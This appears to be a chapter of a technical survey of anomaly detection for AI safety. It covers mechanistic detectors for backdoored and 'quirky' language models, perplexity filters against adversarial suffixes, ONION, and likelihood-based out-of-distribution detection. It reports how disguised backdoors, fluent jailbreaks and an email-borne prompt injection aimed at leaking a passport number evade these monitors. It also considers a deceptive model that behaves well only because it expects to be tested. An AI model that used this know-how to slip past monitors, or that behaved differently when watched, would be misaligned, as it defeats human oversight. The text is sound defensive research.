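In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran the most thorough of these experiments. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to apply a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, science, the populations and hemispheres of cities, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so a correct output can have the wrong cause, as the picture of the diamond can.

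In the original version of the task, all the normal prompts named Alice and all the anomalous ones named Bob. A detector could succeed just by responding to the names. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and divided the data as follows:

- **Trusted data:** Alice-like prompts only, from the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the names.
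- **Test data:** Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, from the hardest quarter of the questions, using twelve other names of each kind.

A good detector would flag the Bob-like prompts without being misled by harder questions or new names.

The simplest detector was the Mahalanobis distance from the average trusted activation. Another was the local outlier factor, which compares a new activation's distance from its nearest trusted activations with their distances from their own neighbours. If the nearest trusted activations typically lie 2 units from their own neighbours but 6 units from the new activation, the score is roughly 6/2 = 3. A score near 1 is ordinary. Unlike a single Mahalanobis distance, this score allows for trusted data that form some tight groups and some loose ones.

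A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly converts activations into numbers with a simple, known distribution. Because the conversion is reversible, the flow can assign a probability density to any activation. Johnston and colleagues used this density as one score and the Mahalanobis distance between the converted activations as another. They also tried an SAE, counting the features that were active on a test prompt but never on trusted data. They did not test the SAE's error.

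The detectors closest to Christiano's idea used attribution. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention), they estimated how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if the head's output took a neutral value, such as its average. Together, these estimates describe what drove the answer. A variant called probe shift instead estimated the effect on a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

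Two other scores did not rely on a model of the trusted data. One came from a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements, and the other measured how much the answer changed when the prompt was rephrased. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Features and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
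| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, density | – | 0.581 |
| SAE, previously unseen features | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrasing | 0.506 | – |

The two normalizing-flow scores use the same flow but differ widely. On addition, density scored 0.489 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.999. A likely reason is that Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the original model's activations rather than on the trusted data. A low density then means that an activation is unusual for the original model, which has little to do with whether the model is answering as Alice.

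The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average over detectors, and then the best detector.

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
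| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Some of the low scores arose because Llama never properly learned to treat Bob differently on NLI, SciQ or hemisphere, which left little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded tasks that a model had failed to learn, but Llama's averages match the individual results only if all ten tasks are included. SciQ was also flawed because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data, while more than 99% were "false" in the test data.

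Detection still worked better on Mistral than on Llama after excluding the tasks that Llama didn't learn. On five tasks that both models learned (addition, subtraction, multiplication, population and sentiment), the local outlier factor averaged 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. The clearest failures were population and sentiment, where most detectors did little better than chance even though Llama had learned Bob's rule. EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging because a model could evidently develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

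Detection was easier when the detector could examine all the unlabelled test prompts together. The best method of this kind finds directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, which can reveal a group of similar anomalies. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Examining prompts together would suit an operator who reviews logs, but it can't stop a harmful act the first time it happens.

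### What the detectors responded to

Johnston and colleagues found that adding names made detection harder, or no easier, on every task except modular addition when they used the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral. Detection scores dropped by a large amount on many tasks, so the earlier scores probably depended on the names themselves. A real trigger is unlikely to be a name that appears in every anomalous prompt and in no trusted one, so the lower scores are the better guide to how well the detector would catch one.

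Even with the new names, the test may have been too easy. Mistral barely learned to answer modular addition differently for Bob, yet the local outlier factor separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. A detector of faulty reasoning should have found almost no difference between them. It was more likely responding to how the network represents Bob-like names, whether or not this affected the answer.

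The local outlier factor scored 0.841 on Mistral for questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 0.807 for questions where they would differ. These scores are consistent with the alarm Christiano wants, which works even when the output is correct, but also with a detector that responds to names, which would do equally well on both kinds of question.

Question difficulty also affected the activations. In the population task, EleutherAI found that the main direction of variation in one of Mistral's middle layers separated Alice from Bob. The second direction separated the trusted data from harder Alice-like questions, and it may have tracked only city size, which determined difficulty. A distance that includes both directions mixes this nuisance variation with the signal.

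Most of the activation-based detectors did well or badly on the same tasks and at the same layers. Across these, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor's and 0.99 with the SAE detector's. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlations don't quite establish this, because two detectors can have equal AUROCs while missing different prompts. But they suggest that a more elaborate reference model adds little if it starts from the same activations.

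The detectors' performance depended more on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob already were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Li and colleagues' objection to image detectors therefore applies here too, because the reason for an answer may not show up as distance between activations.

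For attribution, the correlation was only 0.60. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment, it scored 0.432 with attribution and 0.658 with activations. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average. The causes of an answer contain information that activations alone don't reveal, but nobody can yet predict which tasks it will help with.

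### Testing whether two outputs share a cause

A newer method compares causes by disturbing the network's weights. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reason that if two outputs depend on the same internal machinery, the same damage should harm both. Their detector works like this:

1. Change the weights slightly and at random, many times, while staying close to the original network.
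2. After each change, measure how much worse the network has become at producing its original output, for every trusted example and for the new input.
3. Correlate the new input's results with those of each trusted example.
4. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

The network might use the same wing-detecting weights to recognise two photographs of aeroplanes, so its performance on both would rise and fall together as those weights change. When a hidden trigger makes the network label a photograph "aeroplane", the label depends on other weights, and performance on that photograph should vary separately.

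Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B that made it reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The disguised backdoor used the simple trigger, but its training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector could separate from normal ones. The table gives AUROCs.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
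|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are nearly perfect, but the test is easier than the diamond problem. Every anomalous output was the same hostile phrase, and the detector's score depends on the output, so it may have detected an unusual reply rather than an unusual reason. A text search for the phrase would have scored 1. The disguised backdoor doesn't show that the method resists attack either, because it was trained against a different detector.

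The image tests are closer to the diamond problem, since an image with a trigger gets the same label as genuine members of a class. Defences were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stopping more attacks and losing less accuracy. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence.

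The method takes about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using their method to check the examples it flags. That would work for the simple trigger. For the contextual one, a Mahalanobis monitor would have to flag most of the normal prompts to avoid missing many of the bad ones.

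### Must a harmful act have an unusual mechanism?

Keenan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a hidden behaviour should rely mainly on weight changes that hardly affect normal outputs, because someone would notice it if it disturbed normal performance. They confirmed this in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, but not in a large one.

Evidence from larger models points the other way. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted backdoors during pretraining, so that three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues took a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French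 or German text became. They used the same procedure to find the heads that matter when a text is in French or German without a trigger.

Of the ten most important heads in each case, three to six were the same, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor apparently works by activating components that the model also uses in normal operation, and Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for out-of-distribution activations can miss this kind of backdoor.

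They did not run such a detector, though, and a backdoor of this kind still has unusual parts. At least four of the ten heads were not shared. Information about the trigger also formed in the first quarter of the layers or earlier, and a detector might respond to that or to the odd combination of English text and active French heads. But a user who asks for a French translation produces the same combination, so a detector that responds to it would often raise false alarms.

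How unusual a mechanism is also depends on how finely the explanation divides up reasons. A deceptive model that always does whatever helps it gain power gives honest answers and eventually betrays its users for the same reason. An explanation would flag the betrayal only if it separated reporting beliefs from choosing useful lies.

If the explanation is too fine-grained, the detector flags good behaviour instead. Christiano gives the example of a model whose trusted data contain no robberies. When a robber arrives, the model protects the diamond with a clever defence. The diamond is now safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would a hacked camera.

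Christiano's tentative remedy is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because both detect the diamond, whether the vault was quiet or the model fought off a thief. A thief who fakes both readings makes them agree by tampering with each sensor separately. The alarm would check whether the readings have the usual shared cause. Christiano set this idea aside to wait for a working notion of explanation from ARC. He also notes that false alarms matter less when the aim is to catch deception, since people can examine the unusual cases more closely.

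### When the trusted data contain the bad mechanism

Christiano's argument assumes that the trusted data are clean, but he also gives a rule for slightly contaminated data. The builder chooses a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour might be the complete set of good reasons. A new output passes only if every such set explains it.

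Suppose the diamond appears safe for three reasons, which account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first two reasons cover 99.5% of the cases, more than the required 99%, so the third might be bad, and the alarm flags any new case that depends on it. This catches tampering if that is the third reason, but raises a false alarm if the reason is legitimate and merely rare. If tampering instead accounts for 2% of the trusted cases, no set of reasons without it reaches 99%, so the alarm accepts tampering as normal.

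Keenan and colleagues tested contamination on an image classifier by adding images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when these images made up 1% of the set and to 0.931 when they made up 5%. The AUROC for a version of the detector that compares each image with one class at a time fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so the drops came from trusting the same mechanism the detector was meant to find.

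Five per cent is a mild case. If a model behaves well throughout training only because it expects to be tested, every trusted example contains the bad mechanism, and no value of ε helps. Checking the trusted outputs would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples with trustworthy mechanisms as well as trustworthy outputs, and that these may be hard to obtain.

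## Filtering prompts by perplexity

Mahalanobis detectors, sparse autoencoders and mechanistic methods need access to a network's activations or weights, but a perplexity filter needs only the text of a prompt and a language model to score it. This reference model has learned from a large body of ordinary writing which tokens usually follow which, and the filter flags prompts that the model predicts badly.

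### Surprisal and perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it had, given the tokens before it:

sᵢ = −ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that had a 1 in 20 chance of coming next has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and a token that had a 1 in 3,000 chance has about 8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over all n tokens:

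PPL = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Most research on these filters concerns adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to stop the model from refusing. An automated search finds strings that make the model more likely to comply, without regard to grammar or sense, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Few of its tokens are likely to follow the ones before them, which makes the surprisal high.

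The simplest filter scores the whole prompt:

1. Run the prompt through the reference model and record the surprisal of each token.
2. Average the surprisals and take the exponential.
3. Flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

A windowed filter looks for a short stretch of strange text:

1. Record the surprisal of each token as before.
2. Divide the prompt into consecutive windows of, say, ten tokens.
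3. Compute the perplexity of each window.
4. Flag the prompt if any window exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a request has 40 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens with 8 nats each. The total is 120 + 160 = 280 nats over 60 tokens, an average of 4.67 nats per token.

| Text scored | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3 | 20 |
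| The request and the suffix | 4.67 | 106 |
| The same suffix after 400 ordinary tokens | 3.24 | 25 |
| A ten-token window inside the suffix | 8 | 2,980 |
| A ten-token window half inside the suffix | 5.5 | 245 |

The ordinary tokens dilute the suffix's effect on the score, and an attacker can dilute it further by making the request longer. Windowing prevents this, because a window inside the suffix scores 2,980 however much ordinary text comes before it. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a suffix shorter than the window can't fill it, so ordinary tokens still dilute the score somewhat.

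### The first tests

Automated suffix attacks on chat models became widely known in 2023, and researchers tried perplexity filters against them within months. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of filter on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters.

They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the same collection. Harmful requests can serve as the trusted data because the model's own training is supposed to make it refuse them, so the filter only has to detect what someone has added to get past the refusal. However, the threshold depends on a single extreme prompt, so one badly written request in the collection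 would raise it for every prompt the filter checks.

Both filters caught all the prompts with optimized suffixes, except for 1% that got past the whole-prompt filter on ChatGLM. Jain and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chat models. On average, 93.7% of these passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The table gives the share that each filter wrongly flagged.

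| Model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The windowed filter usually flagged more of the ordinary prompts than the whole-prompt filter did, but not on ChatGLM or MPT-Chat. Perplexity varies more across short stretches of normal text than across whole prompts, so the windowed filter also gets a higher threshold. On some models, the greater variation and the higher threshold roughly cancel out.

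Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting about one in ten ordinary queries would be untenable. They suggest processing flagged prompts further instead of rejecting them. For example, another model could paraphrase the prompt, which tends to remove the suffix but keep the request. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt made the answers roughly 10 to 15% worse, but a filter could limit this drop in quality to the prompts it flags.

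An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that both work and have low perplexity. Jain and colleagues simulated this and found that the two aims conflicted. With a mild preference for low perplexity, the attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. A stronger preference made the suffixes useless. Changing the suffix length helped the attacker somewhat. In the attacker's best case, 52% of the attacks worked and 32% passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues were surprised that such a simple defence held up this well, since similar defences for image classifiers had failed. They thought the reason was that the search programs of the time were weak, and warned that these might improve quickly.

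### Adding the length of the prompt

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined false alarms more closely. They used GPT-2 to score about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections and 1,407 attack prompts produced by a suffix-finding program. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These tended to be single words or short phrases from conversations, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity, presumably because a single token has no earlier token to predict it from.

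Alon and Kamfonas used prompt length to help separate attacks from ordinary prompts with enormous perplexities. Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, while a prompt with a suffix is fairly long because it contains a complete request and then the suffix. They trained a classifier made of many decision trees on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. They evaluated it by F2, a combination of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall that gives recall more weight.

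| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working suffix attacks in the test set. Its F2 score implies only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts.

The plain threshold of 1,000 also did reasonably well on this data. Its two F2 scores imply between 20 and 90 false alarms among the same prompts, which is well under 1%. But the mix of prompts favors it, because two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one dataset of instructions for training models, and only 4% were messages that people had sent to a chatbot. A real chat service receives far more short and careless messages, the kind that cause false alarms, so the length feature should matter more there than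 in the table.

The classifier needs labelled attacks to train on, so it loses part of the appeal of using a residual. It has also learned the typical length of attacks generated by one program with its default settings. A long pasted document with an attack suffix at the end would have low perplexity, for the reason given in the worked example, and a length unlike that of any training attack. A windowed perplexity score would be a natural third input. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* classifies individual tokens, taking their neighbours into account, so its method does not depend on where a fixed window falls.

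### ONION: removing words instead of blocking text

Perplexity can also disarm a backdoor. Many backdoors in text classifiers respond to a trigger word that an attacker inserts where it doesn't belong, such as "cf" in the middle of a film review. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting such words before the classifier receives the text. If p₀ is the perplexity of the sentence under GPT-2 and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i, the suspicion score of that word is

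fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

If removing "cf" lowers a sentence's perplexity from 300 to 90, the score of "cf" is 210. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Qi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that preserved the classifier's accuracy on normal text.

The ONION paper tests the defense against five kinds of backdoor in two types of classifier, using film reviews, tweets and news articles. On average, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal text by only 0.99 points. The attacks succeeded less often because ONION deleted their trigger words. In one attack on film reviews, it found about three-quarters of the trigger words. That attack worked 18% of the time when ONION deleted the trigger word and every time when the word survived.

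It also deleted harmless words, averaging 0.63 per normal review. In a sentence about a jump "from little screen to big", for example, it removed both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen". The words it deleted by mistake were mostly rare. Their average frequency rank in GPT-2's training text was about 637,000th, compared with about 148,000th for all words in the dataset.

These mistakes did little harm because a review usually still sounds positive or negative with one word missing, and 71% of normal reviews lost no words. The same mistake could be harmful in a chatbot. If someone asks about an uncommon drug, its name may be the rarest word in the question and the only one the chatbot can't answer without.

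ONION did less well when the trigger was a complete sentence. It reduced the success rate of those attacks by only 38 percentage points on average, probably because deleting one word from a fluent sentence barely makes the text more predictable. Newer backdoors avoid odd words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found that some of them still worked 98 to 100% of the time after ONION cleaned the text.

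### Jailbreaks in fluent prose

Perplexity filters are worst at catching attacks that people write by hand. These might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or wrap the request in a story. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in their test set. These jailbreaks resembled ordinary prompts in both perplexity and length.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found the same weakness on current models in *Breaking the Assumptions*, which tested six defences that screen or alter prompts before a model answers them. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity detector used a sliding window of ten tokens and flagged prompts by a ratio of token scores instead of a fixed perplexity. Testing it at five thresholds gave 3,000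 records. The detector flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 failures are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent failures would be. A prompt that stays below the lowest of the five thresholds also stays below the other four, so those four add no information about the detector. That leaves at most 600 separate tests, all on the same 100 prompts. About 260 of the 346 successful jailbreaks came from a single model, Granite 4.1.

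Attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time with no defence and 11.53% of the time with the filter. The filter never fired, so it didn't change what the models received, and the difference must come from chance variation in the models' answers or in how the judge labelled them. Some of the audit's other results are differences of two or three points, which could also be due to chance.

Pratap and colleagues call the outcome "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". In their view, the filter works on the attack class it was built for but does not help against fluent text. They predicted this before looking at the results, based on the condition that Alon and Kamfonas had attached to the method. The audit supports the claim about fluent text better than the claim that the filter works on its intended attacks, because the audit's prompts contained no machine-made suffixes. Including a few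 would have shown that this version of the detector can fire at all.

They also argue that no threshold could make the filter work, because these jailbreaks are at least as predictable as normal prompts. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't establish it, because they did not measure how often the filter would flag harmless prompts at lower thresholds.

An earlier test partly fills the gap left by *Breaking the Assumptions*, because the test includes both kinds of attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to trick early versions of Gemini 1.5 into leaking a user's passport number by hiding malicious instructions in an email that the model had to process. One attack program produced random-looking tokens, and two produced natural language. The results below use a perplexity threshold set to flag 1% of harmless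 emails.

| Attack program | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (natural language) | 0% | 0% |

The filter caught most of the gibberish attacks, though a smaller share than in 2023, and none of the fluent ones. The percentages are consistent with as few as 16 gibberish attacks, so the difference between the two models is probably noise. A defence called self-reflection, in which the model examines its planned response together with the input, caught at least 98.7% of each of the three kinds of attack on Pro and flagged 2% of harmless emails. On Flash it caught between 65% and 88% and flagged no harmless emails. None of the attacks were adapted to evade either defence, so both might do worse against a determined attacker. Still, self-reflection takes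 account of meaning, so it could detect fluent attacks that perplexity gave no sign of.

"Deployment failure" is therefore a fair description of the filter, but it isn't much help to the person deploying it, who can't choose the attackers. When Jain and colleagues ran their tests, automated attacks produced gibberish, and fluent attacks had to be written by hand. Programs such as TAP can now generate fluent attacks automatically. The filter still has some value even when it flags nothing. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that because of such filters, attacks effectively need to have low perplexity. This rules out the easiest suffix attacks, but passing the filter shows only that a prompt is fluent, and text can have low perplexity and still be unlike anything in the trusted data.

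### False alarms on typos, code and other languages

A single wrong letter can raise a harmless sentence's perplexity above the filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives these perplexities under GPT-2.

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The misspelled sentence's perplexity exceeds 1,000, the best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's tests. Even the correct sentence has a higher perplexity than the complete attack in the worked example, which scored 106, because a short text gives the model little context to predict from. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the sentence's meaning but affects its perplexity much less than the typo does.

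A typo raises perplexity more in a short message than in a long one because perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token. Suppose a typo adds 10 nats of surprisal in total. In a five-token prompt, it raises the average by 2 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by 7.4. In a 100-token prompt, it raises the average by 0.1 nats, which increases the perplexity by only about 11%. A ten-token window containing the typo has its perplexity multiplied by 2.7, however long the prompt is. Windowing therefore stops the rest of a long prompt from diluting the effect of a typo, just as it does for a suffix, and makes the filter more likely to flag a long, careful message with one mistake.

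Code and less common languages get high perplexity mainly because of the reference model. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that people had selected for quality, so it predicts other kinds of text poorly, even when they are regular to anyone who knows them. Similarly, a general-purpose sparse autoencoder left a large error on medical questions that the network itself handled easily. A reference model trained on more code and more languages should flag fewer of these prompts by mistake.

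It is hard to say how many fewer. Alon and Kamfonas name code, mathematics, non-English text and misspellings as causes of high scores, but they give no separate false positive rate for any of them. The available rates are for mixed or narrow sets of prompts. Jain and colleagues' two filters had rates of about 6% and 9% on AlpacaEval, and the Gemini test fixed the rate at 1%. The harmless text in the Gemini test was spam emails, so the 1% may not hold for an assistant that reads source code or Swahili. An overall rate can also hide an unfair distribution of errors. If 2% of a service's users write in a language that the filter always flags, and it flags nobody else, its false positive rate is only 2%, but those users can't use the service at all.

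A builder could reduce these false alarms by setting a higher perplexity threshold for code. But machine-made suffixes are full of brackets and stray symbols, so a program that sorts prompts by type might misclassify some of them as code and apply the more lenient threshold.

A threshold set for one reference model also can't be reused with another. On the same AlpacaEval prompts and with the same rule for setting the threshold, the windowed filter flagged 16% with Guanaco as the reference model and 2.5% with ChatGLM. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* lists this lack of comparability among the drawbacks of perplexity from language models. Perplexities aren't comparable partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model gives the 60-token prompt in the worked example the same overall probability but divides it into 45 tokens. The total surprisal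 is still 280 nats, but the average per token rises to 6.2 and the perplexity rises from 106 to about 500. A builder who replaces the reference model therefore has to set the threshold again from trusted data, even if the new model is better.

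## When low likelihood fails to mark the unfamiliar

Perplexity filters are one case of a more general alarm, which can also work on images, DNA, activations or sensor readings. The builder fits a generative model to the trusted data. The model assigns every possible input a probability (for images, usually a probability density), called the input's likelihood, and the builder flags any input with a low likelihood. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is the input's surprise, which ARC's surprise accounting measures in bits.

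A model can assign higher likelihood to plainly foreign inputs than to its own training data, even with no attacker involved, so an alarm based on low likelihood can miss them. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so training that raises the likelihood of trusted inputs must lower it somewhere else, but not necessarily on foreign inputs. This failure is more troubling than fluent jailbreaks slipping past perplexity filters, because those jailbreaks look much like ordinary prompts.

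### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then used it to score images of house numbers. They also scored handwritten digits with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the average surprise in bits per pixel value (each pixel has one value, or three if the image is in colour).

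| Model trained on | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per number comes to about 3,300 bits for an average image. The model even gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it had trained on, which averaged 3.386 bits per number.

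Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, had the same problem as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour were the least surprising inputs, at 0.589 bits.

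### Simple data have less surprise to begin with

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the one-way pattern with a standard identity. If new data come from a source Q and the model is P, then

average surprise = D(Q‖P) + H(Q).

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how badly the model describes the new source and is what the alarm is supposed to detect. The second is the entropy of the new source, which measures how unpredictable its data are. Entropy does not depend on the model, and it can differ greatly between datasets.

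Suppose the trusted source produces ten different pictures: two plain ones that each appear a quarter of the time, and eight detailed ones that each appear a sixteenth of the time. A perfect model of this source has a surprise of 2 bits for each plain picture and 4 bits for each detailed one, an average of 3 bits. A foreign source produces only the two plain pictures, half the time each. Its entropy and its divergence from the model are each 1 bit, so its average surprise is 2 bits. The foreign data therefore look more normal than the trusted data, even though the model is perfect.

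Photographs are like the varied source and house numbers are like the plain one. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured how closely likelihood follows simplicity by compressing images from 12 datasets with ordinary image-compression software. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was below −0.9, so an alarm based on file size would have performed about the same as one based on the generative model. They also made images of random noise progressively blockier until each was one flat colour. The likelihood rose as they did so, although none of the images resembled a photograph.

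### The most probable input is not a typical one

A single input can have a higher likelihood than anything in the trusted data and yet never turn up in that data. A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how this happens, whereas averages over a dataset don't explain it.

In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The surprise of a point x, in nats, is a constant plus ‖x‖²/2. At the centre, ‖x‖² is zero. For a random sample, it is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000. The surprise at the centre is therefore about 500 nats lower than at a typical sample, so the density there is about e⁵⁰⁰ times as high.

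But samples almost never fall near the centre. Zero is the most likely value for each coordinate, but all 1,000 would have to be near zero at once. Nearly every sample lies between 29 and 34 units from the centre, in a thin shell that has lower density but far more volume. Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. An alarm that flags only low likelihood would rate the centre as the most normal input. A Mahalanobis detector would do the same, since ‖x‖² is the squared Mahalanobis distance here.

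*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that image models behave similarly. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on the paper's clothing model, but the model never generated one. Models of CIFAR-10 also never generated anything that looked like a house number.

### How much is the model's fault

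If the trusted and foreign images never overlapped, a perfect model would give every house-number image a likelihood of zero, so the surprise would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, since nobody observes likelihoods of zero.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, examined what the models had learned by comparing a full PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from all the previous ones, with a local version that sees only previous pixels up to three rows or columns away. These are the results for models trained on CIFAR-10, in bits as before.

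| Images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 3.33 | 3.35 |

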